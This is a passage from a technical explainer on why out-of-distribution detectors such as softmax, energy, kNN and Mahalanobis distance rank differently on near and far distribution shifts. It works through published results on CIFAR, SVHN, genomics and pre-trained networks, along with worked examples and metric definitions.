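# Why novelty detectors rank differently on near and far distribution shifts

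## What novelty detectors measure, and what counts as near or far

A novelty detector computes a number, the novelty score, for each input to a trained model. The score should be higher the less the input resembles the model's training data. Most of the literature calls this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A novel input comes from outside that distribution and usually belongs to a class the model never learned.

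Classifiers need such a score because they have no output for "none of these". A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

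Dozens of novelty detectors now exist, and their ranking depends on the novel inputs used to test them. A detector that outperforms the others on textures or house numbers may do worse than them on animals similar to those in the training set. This happens largely because the detectors compute their scores from different quantities.

### Features and logits

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns an image into a vector $h$, its features, just before the final layer. That layer computes one raw score per class, the logits $f_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

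$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave such a network an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture and a strange input, a photographed house number from the SVHN dataset. The top class got a probability of 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for the house number, so the probabilities hardly separate the two. The log-sum-exp of the logits, a smooth version of their maximum, does separate them, at 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the house number.

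A detector can therefore work from the logits, or go one step back to the features, and some detectors combine the two. The three basic logit-based scores are these, with signs chosen so that a higher value means more novel:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = -\max_k p_k \qquad s_{\text{maxlogit}} = -\max_k f_k \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability as a baseline, and it has stayed one. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced the maximum logit, partly because softmax probabilities do not suit images that carry several labels at once. The energy score comes from Liu and colleagues, who also derived how it relates to softmax:

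$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k f_k - \log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. The overall level of the logits is useful for detecting novelty because in-distribution inputs tend to have larger logits.

Feature-distance scores ask how far $h$ lies from the features of the training data. The version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales every feature vector to unit length, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and then takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector $z_{(k)}$:

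$$s_{\text{kNN}} = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored training vectors with a summary of them: one mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, for how the features scatter around their means. The score is the distance to the nearest mean, with each direction scaled by how much the training features vary along it:

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

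Strictly, this is a squared distance, but squaring doesn't change how inputs are ranked. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the method, which originally added a little noise to the input and then combined such distances from several layers. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), most later work uses only the last features. A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

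A small invented example shows how differently the two kinds of score can behave. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and only two features. Cats centre on (2, 0) and dogs on (−2, 0). The first feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the second of 0.5. The logits are $2h_1$ for cat and $-2h_1$ for dog, so the second feature plays no part in the classification. Three inputs arrive:

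| Input | Features | Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (2, 0.5) | 4, −4 | 0.9997 | 1.00 |
| Fox | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.69 | 3.28 |
| House number | (2, 3) | 4, −4 | 0.9997 | 36.00 |

For the fox, softmax gives $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+e^{-0.4}) = 0.69$. The fox's distance to the cat mean is $1.8^2/1 + 0.1^2/0.25 = 3.28$, and the dog mean is farther away.

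Each threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary inputs. If cats and dogs are equally common and follow these Gaussians, the softmax rule flags any score below about 0.85, and the Mahalanobis rule flags any score above about 6. Softmax therefore flags the fox and accepts the house number, while Mahalanobis distance does the opposite.

Softmax does not detect the house number because it differs from a cat only along a direction that the final layer ignores. Energy and maximum logit would also miss it, since its logits are identical to the cat's. The fox lies between the two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low, but Mahalanobis distance does not flag it because about a fifth of real cats and dogs lie further from their own class mean than the fox does.

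Real networks also lose information between features and logits, though the example here has only two dimensions and uses numbers chosen to make the point. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a network with 6,144 features and, for CIFAR-10, ten logits. They also pointed out that the features themselves can contain too little information. Ordinary training rewards a network only for separating the known classes, so whatever marks an input as novel may already be lost before the last layer.

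### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers usually score novelty detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random novel input a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the result is the same whichever group is treated as positive.

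Using a detector in practice requires a threshold. To measure the miss rate at 5% false alarms, evaluators use only in-distribution data to set the threshold at the score that 5% of in-distribution inputs exceed. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that score below this threshold, which the detector therefore fails to flag.

Many papers report this quantity as "FPR95" or "FPR@95", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but papers differ on which inputs they count as positive. Müller and Hein, like Liu and colleagues, count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the miss rate just described. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, count novel inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based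 OOD Detector* (2024) follows the OpenOOD set-up but defines the metric with in-distribution inputs as positive.

The difference can be large. A hypothetical detector A scores 90% of novel inputs above every in-distribution input, and its scores for the other 10% are distributed like those of in-distribution inputs. When it flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, it misses 9.5% of novel inputs. To detect 95% of novel inputs, it must flag half of that remaining 10%, and therefore half of all in-distribution inputs. Its FPR95 is 9.5% or 50%, depending on which of these error rates a paper reports under that name.

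Detector B has the reverse flaw. It scores a tenth of ordinary inputs above every novel one and the rest below every novel one. Its FPR95 is 100% on the first meaning and 10% on the second. A reader who compares FPR95 figures from papers that use different meanings could therefore rank A and B in the wrong order.

The choice of metric can also change which detector ranks higher. Liu and colleagues compared softmax and energy on one CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the novel data. Softmax had the higher AUROC (91.89% against 90.96%), but energy had a much lower miss rate at 5% false alarms (35.59% against 48.49%). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while the miss rate depends on a single threshold.

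### Three ways to call a dataset near or far

In a near shift, the novel inputs closely resemble the training data, and in a far shift they differ greatly from it in content and appearance. Researchers classify shifts as near or far in at least three ways, which do not always give the same result.

The oldest way to classify a shift as near or far is to judge by meaning and appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near, because its hundred other classes are also pictures of particular objects. They count digits, textures and scenes as far. This judgement combines two kinds of shift that can occur separately: semantic shift, a change in what the input is, and covariate shift, a change in style, source or background that leaves the class the same. A blurred photograph of a dog shows only covariate shift, and Zhang and colleagues still treat it as in-distribution.

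Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured this kind of similarity by embedding each dataset with CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a common space. They computed four distances between the training set and each novel set, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the novel sets into near, mid and far. SVHN was mid for the CIFAR classifiers and far for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Three sizes of CLIP gave much the same ordering on three of the four distances. The fourth, which compares images with the names of the known classes, was unstable, and they never relied on it alone. They also acknowledge that CLIP may handle fine distinctions poorly, such as those between variants of aircraft, and that the similarity it measures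 may not match the mistakes of the classifier being tested.

Winkens and colleagues measured confusion instead. Their confusion log probability asks how often a classifier would mistake the novel data for known classes even if it had been taught both. They trained five networks on the known and novel classes together, showed them held-out novel images, and added up the probability that landed on known classes. If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability the five networks give to class $k$ for image $x$, then

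$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{k \in \text{known}} c_k(x)\right)$$

where $D$ is the set of held-out novel images. Values close to zero mean near, and strongly negative values mean far. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, leopards score −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. Reading the logarithm as natural, that is about 15% of the probability going to the wrong side for leopards, which resemble cats and dogs, and about 0.5% for oak trees. House numbers run from −12.1 to −7.6, depending on the digit. CIFAR-100 as a whole runs from −7.4 to −0.8, so the dataset that many papers use as their near shift contains some classes that are very near and others that are not near at all.

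The measure needs labelled novel data for training, so it can be used to build benchmarks but not as a detector. It is also asymmetric. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, CIFAR-10 images score between −4.5 and −2.6, and Winkens and colleagues call that pair near. When CIFAR-10 is the known set, the pair is a mixture of near and far.

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, reached the opposite labels with what looks like the same measure. They computed the confusion separately for each known class instead of summing over all of them. That alone lowers the values when there are many known classes, because spreading a fixed amount of confusion evenly over a hundred classes lowers each one's value by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, compared with 2.3 for ten. CIFAR-100 therefore looks further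 from everything when it is the known set. They also picked the cut-off of −6.5 by hand. Their values for CIFAR-10 paired with SVHN range from −7.25 to −6.27, which falls on both sides of the cut-off, but they call that pair far.

The last way to separate near from far is by how poorly detectors perform on each dataset. Zhang and colleagues did this for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that they found near and far hard to define by meaning. They ran detectors on each candidate dataset and put the difficult ones in the near group. This is convenient but partly circular, because detectors will do worse on near data if datasets are labeled near for being difficult. Zhang and colleagues remark on the large gap in AUROC between their two ImageNet groups, and some of that gap must come from the sorting.

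The circularity is only partial because sorting datasets by overall difficulty does not determine which detector wins within each group. But it may bias the comparison. If most of the detectors used for the sorting were logit-based, the near group would include datasets on which logit-based scores happen to fail, and a feature-distance score would look better there than it really is.

### What a ranking reversal is

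Two detectors show a ranking reversal if, with the same trained network and metric, one does better on a given near dataset and the other does better on a given far dataset. This definition compares the detectors with each other, so it is separate from the familiar fact that nearly every detector does worse on near shifts.

Winkens and colleagues list AUROCs for CIFAR-10 classifiers that show scores falling on nearer data, both with and without a change in ranking. From SVHN (house numbers) to the nearer, harder CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance drops from 99.1% to 88.2% and maximum softmax from 89.9% to 86.4%. Mahalanobis distance loses more but still leads on both datasets. A third detector, which compares Gram matrices (correlations among a network's internal feature maps), drops from 99.5% to 79.0%. It beats softmax by 9.6 points on SVHN but trails it by 7.4 on CIFAR-100. Two detectors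 swap ranks when the leader's score falls further than its rival's by more than its original lead. The Gram detector's score fell 17 points further than softmax's, which exceeded its 9.6-point lead.

These figures deserve some caution because Winkens and colleagues seem to have taken them from the papers that introduced each method, so the networks behind them probably differ. The Mahalanobis figures also come from a version tuned on labelled novel data, an advantage that neither softmax nor the Gram detector had.

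Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran a cleaner test. They compared 22 scores on the same networks and sorted the datasets into near and far without using any detector's results. They also counted scores as tied unless a statistical test separated them, which makes noise less likely to be mistaken for a reversal. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, energy and maximum logit led most consistently on near data. On far data, the leaders were mostly scores that use the geometry of the features. So at least some changes in ranking still appear when the definition of near and far is not circular.

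The pattern did not hold for vision transformers that they fine-tuned from pretrained weights. No family of scores was consistently best on the near data, and a different set of scores did best on the far data. Several of these measure the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. Their main metrics were also areas under risk-coverage curves rather than AUROC or the miss rate. These curves track how much error remains among the accepted inputs as the detector accepts more of them. For novelty detection, they compared novel inputs only with in-distribution inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so flagging misclassified in-distribution inputs did not improve a score's results. When they switched to FPR@95, the original best score stayed in the leading group in 83% of 48 comparisons.

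## CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis distance and its relative version

Mahalanobis distance made its name on far shifts. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They then measured how well several scores separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN house numbers:

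| Score | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis distance with input noise | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| Mahalanobis distance from several layers | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| Mahalanobis distance with both additions | 99.14% | 3.58% |

ODIN is a softmax score computed after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input. The "input noise" in the Mahalanobis rows is a similar alteration that nudges each image closer to its nearest class.

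Both additions need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the amount of noise and the weight of each layer using 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, including the novel house numbers. People who deploy a detector rarely have a sample of the novel data in advance, so the team also tuned on adversarial examples, which are images like the training data but altered to fool the classifier. With this tuning, the full method's AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 98.4% to 84.4%, while softmax scored 79.5%.

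The plain distance on the last layer's features needs no such tuning, and it still beat softmax by four points. But Lee and colleagues tested their CIFAR networks only on novel data from house numbers, scenes and small ImageNet pictures. Their main results don't include the harder test of one CIFAR dataset against the other.

### The same score on near shifts

Ren, Fort and colleagues ran that test in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, from scratch on each CIFAR dataset and used the other as novel data. They also used a genomics benchmark, in which a smaller convolutional network learns to sort 250-letter stretches of bacterial DNA into ten classes of bacteria. The novel inputs come from 60 classes that biologists discovered later.

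| Known against novel | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance has the lowest AUROC in every row, and on genomics it is barely better than chance. Relative Mahalanobis distance has the highest in every row, but it leads softmax by less than a point on the CIFAR pairs. Ren and colleagues give no error bars, so leads that small are weak evidence of a real difference. The table supports the claim that the relative version raises Mahalanobis distance to about the level of softmax.

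Together with the house-number result, this appears to show a ranking reversal between Mahalanobis distance and softmax, though the results come from different networks. With CIFAR-10 as the training set in both cases, Mahalanobis distance leads softmax by 4.0 points on house numbers and trails it by 0.8 on CIFAR-100. The five-point deficit appears only when CIFAR-100 is the training set. Ren and colleagues report no far-shift results that could test this reversal on a single network.

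### Which directions carry the signal

To see why the plain distance does badly, it helps to write it as a sum. Let $v_1, \dots, v_D$ be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. These are perpendicular directions in feature space along which the training features vary without correlation. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $v_i$, then

$$(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\big(v_i \cdot (h-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

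Dividing by $\lambda_i$ makes each term average 1 over the training data when each input is measured from its own class mean. Directions in which the features vary little therefore count as much as those in which they vary widely.

Ren and colleagues plotted these terms for the network trained on CIFAR-100. Along the 120 or so directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class means than CIFAR-100 images were. Along all the other directions, the two groups had about the same average distance. These other directions add a large, randomly varying amount to every input's score, which obscures the difference in the first 120.

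One remedy is to leave out the uninformative directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi had already proposed such a score, the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums only some of the terms. Ren and colleagues computed it for the leading $d$ directions at every possible $d$, and the AUROC peaked at 79.72% at $d = 76$. But they used the CIFAR-10 results to find that peak, which a user without novel data could not do.

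On a far shift the useful directions are at the other end of the list. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split its 512 directions after the ninth, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The first nine explain about 70% of the variance. The authors also introduced a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the class labels and measures how far an input lies from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The following AUROCs put their results beside those of Ren and colleagues:

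| Version of the distance | CIFAR-10 against SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 93.92% | 74.98% |
| Leading directions only | 88.09% (first 9) | 79.72% (first 76) |
| Remaining directions only | 94.05% (10 to 512) | Falls as leading directions are dropped |
| Marginal, without class labels | 93.92% | 52.88% |

(The 74.98% comes from Ren and colleagues' analysis of directions and differs slightly from the 74.91% in their main comparison.)

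The low-variance directions alone detect house numbers as well as all 512 directions together. These directions contribute little to classification. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test, a simple classifier that used only the first nine principal components of the features labelled 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the rest labelled 20.5% correctly. House numbers nevertheless vary more along the low-variance directions than CIFAR-10 images do, and dividing by a tiny $\lambda_i$ magnifies this extra variation.

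The contrast is sharpest in the last row, where removing class labels does not hurt the detection of house numbers but lowers the detection of CIFAR-10 images almost to chance. The two columns also differ in training set and network, so the kind of shift may not explain all of the difference. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, Ren and colleagues measured 83.81% for the marginal distance, 4.7 points below the plain distance but far above chance.

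### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues' own remedy keeps every direction and subtracts what the inputs have in common. An earlier study by Ren and others had found that generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, often give novel inputs a high probability. That study compared the model with a second one that captured only the background, and the relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features. It works as follows:

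1. Run the training data through the network and collect the feature vectors.
2. Compute the class means $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, as for the plain distance.
3. Ignore the labels and compute one overall mean $\mu_0$ and one overall covariance $\Sigma_0$.
4. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class, using $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$, and to the background, using $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$.
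5. Subtract the background distance from the distance to the nearest class.

In one line, the score is

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

The method needs no retraining, no novel data and no choice of $d$. It works because the overall covariance equals the within-class covariance plus the scatter of the class means. If all the classes have the same mean along some direction, and the features vary along it independently of other directions, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are identical along that direction, so their terms in the score cancel. Only directions that distinguish the classes remain.

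The score is also a likelihood ratio. If $p_c$ is the Gaussian density of class $c$ and $p_0$ that of the background, then

$$s_{\text{rel}} = -2\,\max_c \log\frac{p_c(h)}{p_0(h)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A high score means that the background density fits the input better than any known class does. The densities don't have to be Gaussian, and Ren and colleagues also tried normalising flows, which are neural networks that learn a density from data. With flows, the subtraction raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 76.10% to 78.34%. The gain is smaller than with Gaussians, and the AUROC is still below that of softmax.

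*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) gives the ratio a more exact meaning using a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model of clusters in which a new point always has some chance of belonging to an unseen cluster. Under this model, when the classes are tight compared with the data as a whole and each has many examples, the relative score closely tracks the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class.

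In that model, the centre of an unseen class comes from the same broad Gaussian as the centres of the known classes. This describes a near shift well, such as a new animal among familiar animals, but it poorly describes a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The relative version compares how well an input fits a known class with how well it fits another class of the same general sort, and the model has no option for an input that fits neither.

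The shared covariance is another simplification. Linderman and colleagues found that the covariances of the thousand ImageNet classes in a vision transformer's features differed by more than sampling error could explain. They therefore proposed versions of the distance that estimate a covariance for each class while also using information from the other classes.

### A simulation worked by hand

Ren and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data simple enough to check by hand. Each input has 1,024 independent dimensions, all with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first dimension, the two known classes have means of −1 and +1, and novel inputs centre on −3 and +3. The other 1,023 dimensions have a mean of zero for all inputs, so they contain no information about class or novelty.

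For a known input, the plain Mahalanobis distance is a sum of 1,024 squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 1,024 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2 \times 1024} \approx 45$. A novel input at +3 lies 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds $8^2 = 64$ to the mean of the sum. The novel input's scatter in the first dimension raises the standard deviation of the sum to 48.

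With so many terms both sums are close to normal, so the chance that a novel sum exceeds a known one is

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{64}{\sqrt{45.3^2 + 48^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.97) \approx 83.4\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Ren and colleagues measured 83.13% with 200 known and 200 novel test inputs, well within sampling error. An eight-sigma departure in the one dimension that matters is about as large as the ordinary fluctuation of the other 1,023 added together.

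For the relative version, the background has mean 0 and variance $1 + 0.25^2 = 1.0625$ in the first dimension, where the variance includes the spread between the classes. In every other dimension the background matches the classes exactly, so the two distances cancel. An input at 3 scores $64 - 9/1.0625 \approx 55.5$, and one at 1 scores $0 - 1/1.0625 \approx -0.9$. Random scatter moves these scores by roughly 15 and 1.4, so the groups almost never overlap, and the measured AUROC was 100%. Ren and colleagues got the same pattern when they trained a one-layer network on the two classes and used its features.

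In explaining this result, they mistakenly write that the log-likelihood ratio is close to zero for a novel input because neither Gaussian fits it. With their numbers, the log ratio at 3 is about −26. The background Gaussian fits the input badly, but the nearest class Gaussian fits it far worse, and the detector uses this difference.

The same set-up can be reversed by keeping the novel inputs' class means at −1 and +1 in the first dimension and moving the inputs by half a standard deviation in each of the 1,023 shared dimensions. Ren and colleagues did not do this, and the figures here are calculated rather than measured. Each shared dimension now adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the sum on average, or about 256 in total. The novel sums have a standard deviation of 55, and the AUROC of the plain distance is $\Phi(256/71.6) \approx 99.98\%$. In the relative version, the shift enters both distances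 equally and cancels, so novel inputs score exactly like known ones.

| Calculated result | Plain: AUROC | Plain: miss rate at 5% false alarms | Relative: AUROC | Relative: miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs differ in the class dimension | 83% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Novel inputs differ slightly in all shared dimensions | 99.98% | Under 0.1% | 50% | 95% |

Changing the direction of the shift is enough to completely reverse the ranking of these two scores, even though they share the same features. The size of the shift matters much less. A shift of half a standard deviation per dimension would be too small to notice in any single dimension, but the plain Mahalanobis distance adds up a thousand such differences.

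House numbers partly resemble the second row. The relative version subtracts the marginal distance, which detected house numbers as well as the full Mahalanobis distance did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. But real features seldom divide so neatly into class dimensions and shared ones, so the cancellation is usually incomplete. Linderman and colleagues report that both versions are among the best scores for vision transformers on the OpenOOD benchmark, which includes far shifts.

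### Choosing directions without novel data

If the problem is that some directions obscure others, choosing better directions should help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using three novel datasets and four networks trained on ImageNet. For each pair of network and novel dataset, they found the main directions of variation in the known and novel features together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC.

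The gain averaged more than 10 points. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and a linear classifier trained on labelled known and novel features. This strongly supports Ren and colleagues' diagnosis on larger images and newer networks. But the choice of directions did not transfer. On one transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, made textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals harder to detect. Li and colleagues conclude that the relative version can't solve the problem in general because it learns its covariances from the training data alone.

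Choosing different directions also cannot recover information that the network never learned. The same authors trained a small network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

Two other detectors try to use the class structure without discarding the rest. *WDiscOOD* (2023) describes a detector that splits the features into a part that distinguishes the classes and a residual part, and scores both. The detector in *MahaVar* (2026) keeps the distance to the nearest class and adds the variance of the distances to all the classes. Known inputs are close to one class mean and far from the others, so their variance is high. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the variance was lower for every novel dataset tested than for known inputs. Unlike the relative version,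 neither method subtracts the background distance that is so useful for detecting house numbers.

### Pre-trained networks

All the CIFAR networks discussed so far were trained from scratch on small images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) instead fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, a standard model (ViT-B/16) scored 95.53% using plain Mahalanobis distance and 91.89% using softmax. The best previously published result was about 85%.

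They also tested a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer on near and far datasets. These are its AUROCs:

| Novel dataset | Trained on CIFAR-100: Mahalanobis | Trained on CIFAR-100: softmax | Trained on CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | Trained on CIFAR-10: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 96.23% | 92.13% | 98.52% | 97.79% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 93.95% | 88.37% | 98.51% | 97.14% |
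| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.80% | 97.15% | 99.58% | 98.77% |
| Textures | 99.03% | 96.28% | 99.97% | 99.59% |

Mahalanobis distance leads in all eight comparisons, so its ranking against softmax does not reverse on this network. For the model trained on CIFAR-100, its lead is larger on the near shift (4.1 points) than on house numbers (0.7 points). The weakness on near shifts that Ren and colleagues diagnosed therefore occurs only with some networks.

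Architecture and pre-training both affect how well Mahalanobis distance works. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it reached 81.71% with a moderate-size pre-trained ResNet from the Big Transfer (BiT) family and 90.10% with a much larger one. It reached 88.78% with a transformer pre-trained without labels, and 93.05% with one pre-trained with labels and stopped early so that its classification accuracy was about the same. ImageNet-21k contains many animals and vehicles, so these networks had probably already learned to recognise the dogs and trucks that serve as novel classes in this test.

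These scores leave little room for improvement. In a rough human benchmark by Fort and colleagues, one author sorted 3,780 images by hand and reached an AUROC of about 96%. Some of the errors come from the datasets. For example, CIFAR-10 contains a fox labelled as a cat, and its automobiles include vans like those in CIFAR-100's bus class. But when Fort and colleagues gave the hybrid network one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC rose to 98.70%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.46%. The features therefore contain more information about novelty than Mahalanobis distance extracts.

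*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a more extreme form of the same gap. Balachandran searched 24 standard benchmark pairs for any that a linear classifier with access to the labels separates almost perfectly while every unsupervised detector stays below 65%. Only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 met both conditions. Balachandran attributes such gaps partly to the scaling step in Mahalanobis distance, which shrinks the high-variance directions that hold the signal.

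Ren and colleagues also compared the plain and relative versions on pre-trained networks, before and after fine-tuning. These included CLIP, the image-and-text network described earlier, and BERT, a text transformer that they also trained on DNA sequences. The CLINC benchmark contains requests to a virtual assistant, and the novel requests match none of the intents the classifier was trained to recognize.

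| Network, known against novel | Before: plain | Before: relative | After: plain | After: relative | After: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BiT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% | 85.65% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | – | – | – |
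| CLIP, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 83.57% | 91.19% | – | – | – |
| BERT, CLINC intents | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| BERT, genomics | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

(BiT on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is missing because Ren and colleagues print identical figures for it with and without fine-tuning, which is probably a copying error.)

Before fine-tuning, the relative version always scores higher, by 3 to 16.5 points. After fine-tuning, the plain version scores higher in three of the five rows, and the two differ by at most 1.4 points except on genomics. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish classes, so there is less noise to cancel. This is a conjecture, since they did not repeat their analysis of individual directions on the fine-tuned networks.

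Later work supports the general idea that the network's geometry determines how well Mahalanobis distance performs. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that two properties of the training features, both measurable without novel data, together strongly predict the method's success across pre-trained models. One is roughly the number of directions that the data fill around a typical point, and the other is how quickly the variance within classes falls from the leading directions to the rest.

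### The effect of training length

Genomics is the exception to the recovery after fine-tuning, and Ren and colleagues traced it to how long the network trains. After 50,000 steps, their convolutional network had a test accuracy of 82.20%, and plain Mahalanobis distance detected novel bacteria with an AUROC of 66.19%. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 85.71%, but the AUROC had dropped to 53.10%. The relative version improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

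The fine-tuned BERT model behaved the same way. Its plain Mahalanobis AUROC peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, when test accuracy was 83.97%, and fell to 55.87% by the end. Fort and colleagues report the same peak value as their main genomics result, ahead of softmax at 73.53%. They used a validation set containing novel bacteria to choose the best stopping point for each score. Their table lists the result with an accuracy of 89.84%, the figure Ren and colleagues give for the finished model.

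The ranking of Mahalanobis distance and softmax on the same benchmark depends on when training stops. Mahalanobis distance leads by 4 points at checkpoints chosen with novel data, but trails by 16 at the end of training. A user with no novel data who trains until accuracy stops improving would get the 16-point deficit.

Genomic data can also be used to check whether feature distance follows real dissimilarity. Fort and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each of the 60 novel classes to its closest known class. With the convolutional network, this distance did not correlate with the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ($r^2 = 0.0000$) and correlated only weakly with that of softmax ($r^2 = 0.119$). The correlation was clearer for both scores with the pre-trained BERT model.

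## Toy datasets, and a classifier that has seen the novel data

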